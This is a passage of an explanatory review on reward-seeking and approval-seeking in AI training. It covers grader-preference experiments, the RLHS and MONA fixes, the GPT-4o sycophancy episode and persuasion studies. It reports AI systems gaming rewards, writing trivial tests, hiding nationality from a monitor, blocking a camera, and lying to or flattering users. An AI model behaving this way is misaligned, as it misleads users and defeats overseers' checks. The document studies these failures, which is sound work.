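They first tried teaching one preference at a time, which failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain way of writing code, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The final design therefore always sets the grader against another party, as in the promise experiment. If G is the grader, D is the other party and R is how often a copy's work has some feature f, the measure is

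R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please.

For o3, the team also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the size of the trend varied between tasks. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, o3's preference between them changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular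 rather than to authority in general.

Learning to cheat had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its tests sided with the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less strongly. The shorter account also describes a second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports, in which the behavior of a late version of o3 again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than an early version's did.

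The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks (87%), so learning this didn't make it less honest. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time, so it could behave honestly, and mostly did so when it believed that honesty would earn reward. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because they all drew attention to honesty.

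One reader of Højmark and colleagues' paper objected that o3 had not yet had the safety training that would teach it to follow OpenAI's wishes, and that it is strange for a model to believe a company's leaders have a firm policy on quotation marks. The first objection does limit what the results can show about finished products. The second doesn't apply to the honesty tests, where it is unsurprising that a company's leaders want honesty. Højmark and colleagues also restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested and can't rule out that something in the documents accidentally favoured the grader. In some of the tasks, the models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them.

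### Does variety in training make it worse?

The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model side with its grader enough for this method to detect.

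How varied the training is may matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A hypothetical example shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training. If the rounds are split evenly among 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 rounds to learn what works in each, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. In both cases, the model can practice trying to work out what the grader will reward in all 10,000 rounds, so variety favors that habit over skills that work in only one environment.

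*Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can take over even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the relationship follows a power law. One commenter on *Physics of RL* added that reward-seeking must also carry over between environments more easily than the model can learn each environment's own skills.

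Harmless abilities carry over too, such as arithmetic, as another comment in the discussion pointed out. So does the habit of trying to do what the developers intended. That habit and reward-seeking are both useful everywhere, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something the developers didn't want. If that is right, adding a thousand new environments with careless graders should worry a developer more than adding a thousand with accurate ones. The Apollo team tested its framework on different training pipelines. It would be useful to know whether training a model like Olmo on a wider range of tasks makes the missing effect appear.

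### From the next rating to the next decade

A model that sides with its grader may not care what people will think in twenty years. Redwood Research's work on fitness-seeking AIs describes a typical reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions, with no goal shared between its copies. Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The second kind could have long-term plans, but the experiment gives no evidence that o3 had any.

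The manipulation experiments had short horizons as well. Williams and colleagues' main conversations lasted one or two turns. When they trained over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbots didn't become much more harmful. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, and in some of Carroll and colleagues' formal examples, a longer horizon makes influence less attractive.

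A model trained only on short horizons might still develop longer ones. In the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a critic argued that training should favour sneaky attempts to gain power only if they succeed within the period that the reward covers, which is currently short. The reply was that training which seems certain to produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones. The critic agreed that this could happen, and saw it as a reason to want MONA, a training method designed to keep such attempts from being rewarded. But the critic thought it justified saying only that long-term scheming "might happen", not that the whole approach was doomed, and the experiments so far support nothing stronger.

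None of these experiments gave a model a choice between approval now and more approval much later. Researchers could offer that choice with a version of Højmark and colleagues' method. They could teach one copy of a model that today's grader wants honest reports while next year's reviewers will prefer flattering ones, teach another copy the reverse, and see whose preferences each copy follows. A model that cared only about its current reward should ignore next year's reviewers.

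## Experiments that change when approval is given

Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot could earn good ratings by lying because its users rated it before they reached the airport. Researchers tried two fixes in 2025. One lets the judge see the outcome before giving a rating. The other has the judge predict the outcome, but changes the training so that later approval doesn't add to the reward for the AI's current action.

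### Waiting for the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tested delayed verdicts on a shopping chatbot. In a typical case, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see all the features of the shop's three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys a television or leaves.

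The researchers measured how well the customer really did with a score they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid

Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore scores about 0.77.

During training, a larger language model played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the shop with the better service, and the chatbot was trained on these choices. In one version, the customer chose straight after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first found out whether its purchase had the required feature. The table shows the results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. PPO trains a chatbot using a reward model's scores for answers it generates during training, while DPO trains it directly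 on a fixed set of choices.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost as satisfied as the scale allows. The chatbot had learned to tell customers that televisions had features the sets lacked. When it was trained on feedback given with hindsight, customers were less satisfied but did much better.

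The researchers then tested two chatbots, based on Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Each person had one shopping task and talked to one of the chatbots, which gave prepared answers. People rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight |
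|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned items) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so asking them to rate more carefully would probably not have helped much. The purchases were pretend, though, and a single fact was enough to show that one was bad, whereas few important decisions are that easy to check.

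### If the chatbot could change the customer

A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. Hindsight replaces the expectation with an outcome from a separate simulation. Liang and colleagues keep the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can affect it only through what the customer buys. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

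They also prove that people's verdicts get closer to the truth as they see more of the outcome. Suppose each step of an outcome counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1, and the best and worst possible steps differ by one point. If people see N steps, their estimate of the difference between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible error is 9 points when N is 0, but only about 0.05 when N is 50.

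The proof's argument for long delays assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. In the experiment, the simulated customer's instructions stated the requirement, and nothing the chatbot said could change it. Suppose instead that none of the televisions has 8K resolution and the chatbot persuades the customer that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K. The customer buys a 4K television and is still pleased after learning that it is 4K, even though the purchase scores −1 by the original requirement. The chatbot might even be right about 8K, so scoring is much easier when the requirement is fixed, as it was in the experiment. If the AI can change people's preferences, a longer delay makes their approval reflect the changed preferences more closely.

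The chatbot can also benefit from what the customer never finds out. In one test, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the customer needed, one for $950 and the other for $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight said only the $950 one had them. The customer bought it, and in hindsight would have learned that its racks were adjustable, but not that the cheaper machine had them too. Liang and colleagues report this as a failure and suggest that limited hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide prices.

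To evaluate the safety plan that nobody can fully check, a developer would have to simulate twenty years and then choose who judges the outcome. If the simulated people living at the end of those twenty years judge it, a plan that brainwashes them scores well, just as it would under eventual approval in the real world. It seems safer to show the simulated outcome to people as they are now, as Hibbard proposed.

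### Training on one step at a time

A group at Google DeepMind took the other approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score from a strategy its developers wouldn't want, and at least two of the steps pay off only in combination. Training works as follows:

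1. Developers divide a task into steps, such as writing one message or making one change to a program.
2. The system takes a step.
3. An overseer rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without checking what actually comes of it.
4. The training algorithm uses this rating, plus any immediate reward, to adjust how the system takes that step. It gives the step no credit for rewards that arrive later.
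5. The system takes the next step, and the process repeats.

At step i, with the world in state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + the expected value of Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j)

and MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r is the reward for a step, r_I is MONA's immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The sum in the ordinary objective runs over all later steps, so a system can gain by doing something now that makes later rewards easier to get. MONA drops the sum, so any concern for the future has to come from the overseer's approval. This makes MONA a training version of Christiano's approval-directed agents.

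Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA's objective, a system choosing a step has an incentive to control the present state and the rewards for that step, but not later states or rewards. The system can still gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking, so MONA does nothing about sycophancy in a single answer. David Lindner, one of the researchers, says that ordinary training on human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because it usually optimises one response at a time.

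### Tests with code, loans and boxes

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that thorough tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and that the program then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests (0.8 + 1 = 1.8) over thorough ones (0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5). MONA uses only the first score, so it favours thorough tests (0.9) over trivial ones (0.8).

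The real systems behaved in much the same way. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, then a program that always gave that answer. It scored highly in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model scored lower in training but better on the separate tests, although both versions used the same rewards.

In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), the host asked why MONA should discourage trivial tests, since they were correct too. Lindner thought the model that rated the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the extra reward for setting up a trick, but if the overseer rates the set-up as highly as honest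 work, the result depends on what the model being trained already tends to do.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan after reading only its own summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

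With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model warned that she had very little disposable income. The ordinary system made nearly perfect decisions this way, while the MONA system got about 70% right, roughly the best possible without using nationality. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary system still hid it. They suspect that the model already avoided the subject, so this experiment is better evidence about the effect of cutting off later rewards than about how well an overseer can guide a model.

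The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the task ended once the camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so it could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. The approval it received was based on estimates of how much reward a well-behaved agent would go on to earn.

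MONA lowered measured reward in all three experiments. In the loan experiment it also led to fewer correct decisions, because nationality did predict which decisions were correct. The developers wanted that trade-off. The experiments are weaker evidence about tasks where the strategy that MONA misses is both strange and good. In theory, if the approval for a step equals the reward a given expert would earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA system earns at least as much as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance and don't recommend it for today's systems, whose mistakes they think developers can still catch and correct.

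### How far ahead can an overseer see?

An overseer has to judge a step by its expected results without checking the actual ones, because otherwise later rewards can get back into training through the approval. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan system. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of a model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the quality of its decision as approval in place of an opinion of the summary. The system soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar's team cites this as a danger of hindsight feedback, including the kind that Liang and colleagues use.

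An overseer who thinks ahead can also base immediate approval on the approval they expect to give later. In the interview, Filan imagines an AI that happens to make a slightly intoxicating chemical. The overseer foresees feeling good and giving it a thumbs-up later, takes this as a sign of success, and gives it a thumbs-up now. The AI then learns to make stronger versions. The overseer is unaltered when approving each step, but approves only by deferring to their future, altered self. This effectively rewards the AI for eventual approval, even though each reward is given immediately.

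Filan noticed that an overseer is most likely to reward manipulation when they foresee that a step will lead to high approval but not that manipulation will produce it. An overseer with less foresight wouldn't reward the step for that later approval, and one with more would object to the manipulation. Lindner doubted that one person would often be in this position, but agreed that a prediction market might be. Traders could notice that a loan summary will lead to a profitable decision, and bet accordingly, without telling anyone that it hides the applicant's nationality.

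Filan's other example is an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can predict that the company or program will reach the target, but not what it will do on the way. A rule against approving such setups would be hard to apply because, as Filan said, even talking with friends can get other people working on your goals. Lindner accepted that designers have to keep predictions like this out of the approval, but said he had no general way to do it.

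Farquhar and colleagues propose that the overseer judge how useful a step looks, assuming the AI will continue the task. Asking whether the step would help the overseer finish the task themselves is safer, but it rules out plans that only the AI could carry out. Simulating the rest of the task would allow more plans, but also more ways to trick the overseer. If the overseer waits until the task is finished in the real world and judges each step by the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

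Lindner would choose the longest step in which the AI can't cause a catastrophe or set up something people can't reverse. On a research task, that might mean checking the AI's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Developers can also let training look a few steps ahead. In the grid experiment, this made up for random errors in the approval, but looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Lindner was surprised by how little the random errors mattered. He expects consistent biases to be more of a problem, and raters' leaning towards agreement is one such bias.

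A shorter horizon does not necessarily make an agent worse at the task or safer. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which one path earns 1, −10 and 100 points over three steps and the other earns −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the better path by luck, while one that looks two steps ahead picks the worse path. As in Carroll and colleagues' models, a somewhat longer horizon can change which policy is best for the agent, for better or worse.

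### Can a system trained this way do difficult work?

Byrnes wrote *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* in 2023, when MONA was called process-based supervision. He agrees that the method avoids rewarding an AI for gradually seizing more power in the real world. But he expects it to train AIs to make proposals look better than they are, with explanations that become subtle manipulation and then falsehoods that auditors can't check. He thinks this is much less bad than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

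His main objection is that such an AI may never do anything important. He compares it to an employee who believes the world will end as they press Send, and that their boss will then judge whether the email seemed like a good idea. This employee doesn't care whether anyone reads the email, so the project's progress depends entirely on the boss's judgement.

The boss may know too little to do this. Byrnes imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That could be an excellent question, but the boss would need to know the design, the engineering and the metallurgy to judge it. Even if the boss can recognise a good proposal, training also has to favour it over perhaps a million similar ones that would get the project nowhere.

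Steps meant to gather information are even harder to judge. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225. It may already know the rules. The auditor can check whether the request sounds reasonable, but not whether the AI is unsure, so the AI learns to make requests that an unsure AI might plausibly make.

Byrnes also cites move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts would not have played. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is weaker evidence against MONA than it seems. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and AlphaGo's opponent thought hard about his reply. Some other computer innovations in Go make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. This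 experiment would be useful because it would be easy to measure how much skill is lost with MONA.

Lindner also argues that judging an idea is easier than inventing it. He often recognises great ideas in students' research proposals that he wouldn't have had himself. He expects MONA systems to become better researchers than their overseers, though perhaps not as good as the best systems that ordinary training could produce. This is a good answer to the argument from move 37. It is less convincing about the bolts, because people write research proposals for outsiders, while most steps in a long project only make sense to those who have worked on it. The AI could explain each step, but Byrnes expects manipulation in those explanations.

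For simple computer tasks, the overseer may not need much foresight. A commenter on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, asked whether the AI would just learn to fool its judges. The reply was that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The reply also suggested showing the overseer the next screen, which should prevent many silly mistakes. The overseer would then be judging each action partly by its outcome, which seems harmless for a restaurant booking but less so when the AI might have altered the screen.

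Byrnes also worries that an AI may come to care about the future for its own sake, since it has to consider the future to predict what auditors will think, as they consider it too. Training would remove this motive if it lowered the AI's ratings, but the motive would usually raise them until the AI found an opportunity to act on it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about what the AI wants. Byrnes limits his conclusions to AIs that learn roughly as brains do, and he worries that his objections have good answers he hasn't found.

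### Forecasts from an AI that cares only about next month

If training produced an AI that cared only about its next reward, people would have trouble getting it to think honestly about the distant future. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026) proposes a way to do this, based mostly on Mallen's ideas. The proposal considers an AI that forecasts accurately up to a month ahead. If people ask it in August about a November election, it gives an answer that looks impressive immediately, because nobody in training ever waited three months to score one.

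The proposal replaces the long forecast with a chain of short ones. In August, the AI predicts what it will say in September, and in September it predicts what it will say in October. In October, it predicts the election result. Developers score each answer against the next one, and the October answer against the actual result.

The argument works backwards from the election. In October, the AI does best by giving its honest probability. Knowing this, it does best in September by predicting its October answer, and in August by predicting its September answer. If it could foresee in August that its later answers would be wrong, it would also expect to notice and correct the error by then. Each reward arrives within a month, but all the answers depend on the election result.

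Small biases can build up along the chain. If each answer adds a bias of three percentage points towards good news to the bias already in the next answer, the total over ten answers is 30 points. Training should correct some of this, because each added bias makes an answer miss its target.

Arun's other warnings apply more directly to human approval. The developers have to control the rewards until the last step, because an AI that expects other AIs to take over first may say whatever those AIs would reward. A forecast can also make itself come true. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies read that their competitors will speed up, so they speed up too. Similarly, the forecast "People will approve of this plan in twenty years" could come true if publishing it made people trust the plan.

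Arun advises developers against using these forecasts to reward another AI, because an AI rewarded for favorable forecasts of a distant measurement could learn to tamper with the measurement. If the measurement were people's approval in twenty years, the second AI would still be pursuing eventual approval but would receive its reward early.

### Comparing the two repairs

| | RLHS | MONA |
|---|---|---|
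| Who judges | A customer whose requirement stays the same | An overseer, perhaps with help from other people or AIs |
| When | After seeing a simulated outcome | After each step, without checking what comes of it |
| What the AI can change before the verdict | What the customer believes, buys and never finds out | How the present step looks to the overseer |
| What happens if the AI can change the judge's preferences | The AI can gain by changing them before the verdict | Earlier steps may change them, but training gives those steps no credit for higher ratings later |

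The entries in the last row are inferences from the two training objectives, since neither experiment let the AI change what its judge wanted.

If the AI writing a safety plan recommended extra computers now so that it could win readers over later, MONA would remove the reward for doing so, unless the overseer approved of the recommendation for some other reason. MONA would still reward a reassuring summary, because the plan and its summary are part of the same step. RLHS could penalize the summary if the simulation showed that the plan had failed. But the simulation would have to predict accurately how more powerful AIs will respond to the plan, and the people asking for the plan don't know that.

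## What deployed systems and studies of people show

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI added ratings from real users to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and within days many of them noticed that it had started to flatter them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains that several reward signals score each reply during training, including on whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version flattered people, validated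 their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh those impressions against the good results, and it decided to release the update. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

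Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They cite three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, although OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged the problem. The March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

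This is good evidence that training on approval can make a deployed system try harder to please people, even when other reward signals work against it. It is weaker evidence about how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once. Users also disagreed about the update, which testers had liked but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated as soon as it came out.

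### Waiting longer for the verdict

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead, but gave no formula or time span. This was a move from immediate approval towards eventual approval, made for the usual reason, to get rid of flattery. OpenAI also announced remedies that don't depend on later approval, such as training techniques and instructions that explicitly discourage sycophancy.

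A company needs some way to measure long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about how long people spent on ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, was asked on the podcast BG2Pod to divide points between possible measures of success. He said he would put all the points on long-term retention, meaning how many users keep coming back.

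A user who returns because ChatGPT solved their last problem counts the same toward retention as one who returns because they no longer trust their own decisions. Measuring retention also didn't expose the problem with the April update. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the flattering version did best in user tests partly because people were more likely to come back to it every day. A test before launch can't show whether they would have kept coming back for a year, so measuring retention over a longer period might still have exposed the problem.

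GPT-4o's retirement gives some idea of what people think after more time has passed. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Their approval was sincere, and many of them had presumably had months to reconsider. But this evidence can't show whether GPT-4o had changed what they wanted from a chatbot or they had always wanted something like it and everyone else had moved on.

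A company can also lose users by making its model's behaviour safer. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated people less than before and pushed back against delusions. In October, Turley told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI doesn't appear to want its models to pursue long-term approval. In March 2026, it wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, as well as its Model Spec, a public document describing how they should behave. No deployed system is known to have eventual approval as its goal. However, if a company creates many versions of a model and releases the one people return to most, it is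 selecting for whatever brings people back. That includes any influence on people that does so, even if none of the versions is trying to influence anyone.

### Measures other than satisfaction

Developers have begun to use measures that depend less on whether people are pleased. OpenAI tests how consistently its models follow the Model Spec, and reports 72% compliance for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. A chatbot can't raise this score by winning over its users, because the standard is written in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI advised businesses to judge AI by finished work, such as customer issues resolved or contracts reviewed, and to measure it in the system where the work happens. That makes sense for a help desk, but finished work is hard to define for someone who wants advice about their marriage.

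Another option is to ask how people's lives are going. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to Hamza Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Young adults reported the steepest fall in how capable they felt. Asking about capability separately is useful because people can be satisfied with an assistant that makes them less able to manage without it. But more than two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and people who use AI deliberately may differ from other users in many other ways.

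To test for similar effects, outside researchers Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* and had another model score the conversations. The tested models behaved in the desired ways in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on supporting users' learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. The benchmark measures how models behave, but because the users were simulated, it can't show whether real people lose skills.

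### How far a conversation can move people

An AI that sought eventual approval by changing people would need the change to last until they gave their verdict. The best evidence on this comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular side. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

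Compared with people who had no such conversation, those who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the model's side. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 10.5 points. The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 2.9 |
| Choosing the replies most likely to change beliefs (open models) | 2.3 |
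| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The study in the second row is closest to the argument about approval because its method rewards changing people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's beliefs. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and used the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model from 2024. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

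The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The comparison with written messages implies an immediate effect of about 10 points in that experiment, so about 4 points were left. With only one follow-up, it is unclear whether the remaining effect would also have faded.

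An assistant that people use every day might have a lasting influence even if the effect of each conversation fades. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total would then level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation. This estimate is probably too high, since the same arguments should work less well each time, but fading is still reassuring only if the conversations stop.

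Some changes seem to last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with about 2,200 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't noticeably faded after two months. Most people would welcome this result, presumably including many of the participants. It also means a short conversation can sometimes durably change a belief someone holds quite firmly.

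These effects are very far from control over a society's opinions. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and heard from one AI on one issue, with no rival answering it. Outside a study, they would also hear from friends, journalists and other AIs. Hackenburg and colleagues' fitted curve predicts only about 3 more points for a hundredfold increase in computing power, which doesn't suggest that larger models will suddenly become irresistible. However, the curve describes models arguing for nine minutes. A takeover would more likely involve an AI that could also decide what people read, or silence people who disagreed with it, and persuasion experiments don't measure that.

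### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can influence people who ask it about a quarrel just by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), with 1,604 participants. Some read replies to an imagined dispute, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

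The sycophantic chatbot changed the people who were rating it, and they gave it better ratings. However, the changes were in what people said they would do, and the researchers measured them immediately, so some participants may still have apologised later.

### Losing one's own judgement in real conversations

In ordinary use, people choose what to talk about, and nobody has told the chatbot to change their minds. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could undermine people's own judgement: people could come away with false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or let Claude take over actions that ought to express their values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

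Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

In the worst conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed people's beliefs that they were being watched or had a divine mission. It rarely introduced these beliefs itself. Usually, the person asked for validation, Claude gave it, and the person built on the answer. The person and the chatbot seem to encourage each other, though developers can change only the chatbot's part.

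Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were still above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But they were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, often because the users had come to regret it. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then felt that it "wasn't me".

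Asking people for their verdict later would probably help with the messages, because the people who sent them found out that something was wrong. It would help much less with the false beliefs, because most people who acted on them still believed them and had no reason to complain. The false beliefs are the closest parallel in deployed systems to the problem with eventual approval.

The ratings can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Only some users give ratings, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues saw one conversation at a time, so they would have missed people who later regretted something but never told Claude. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

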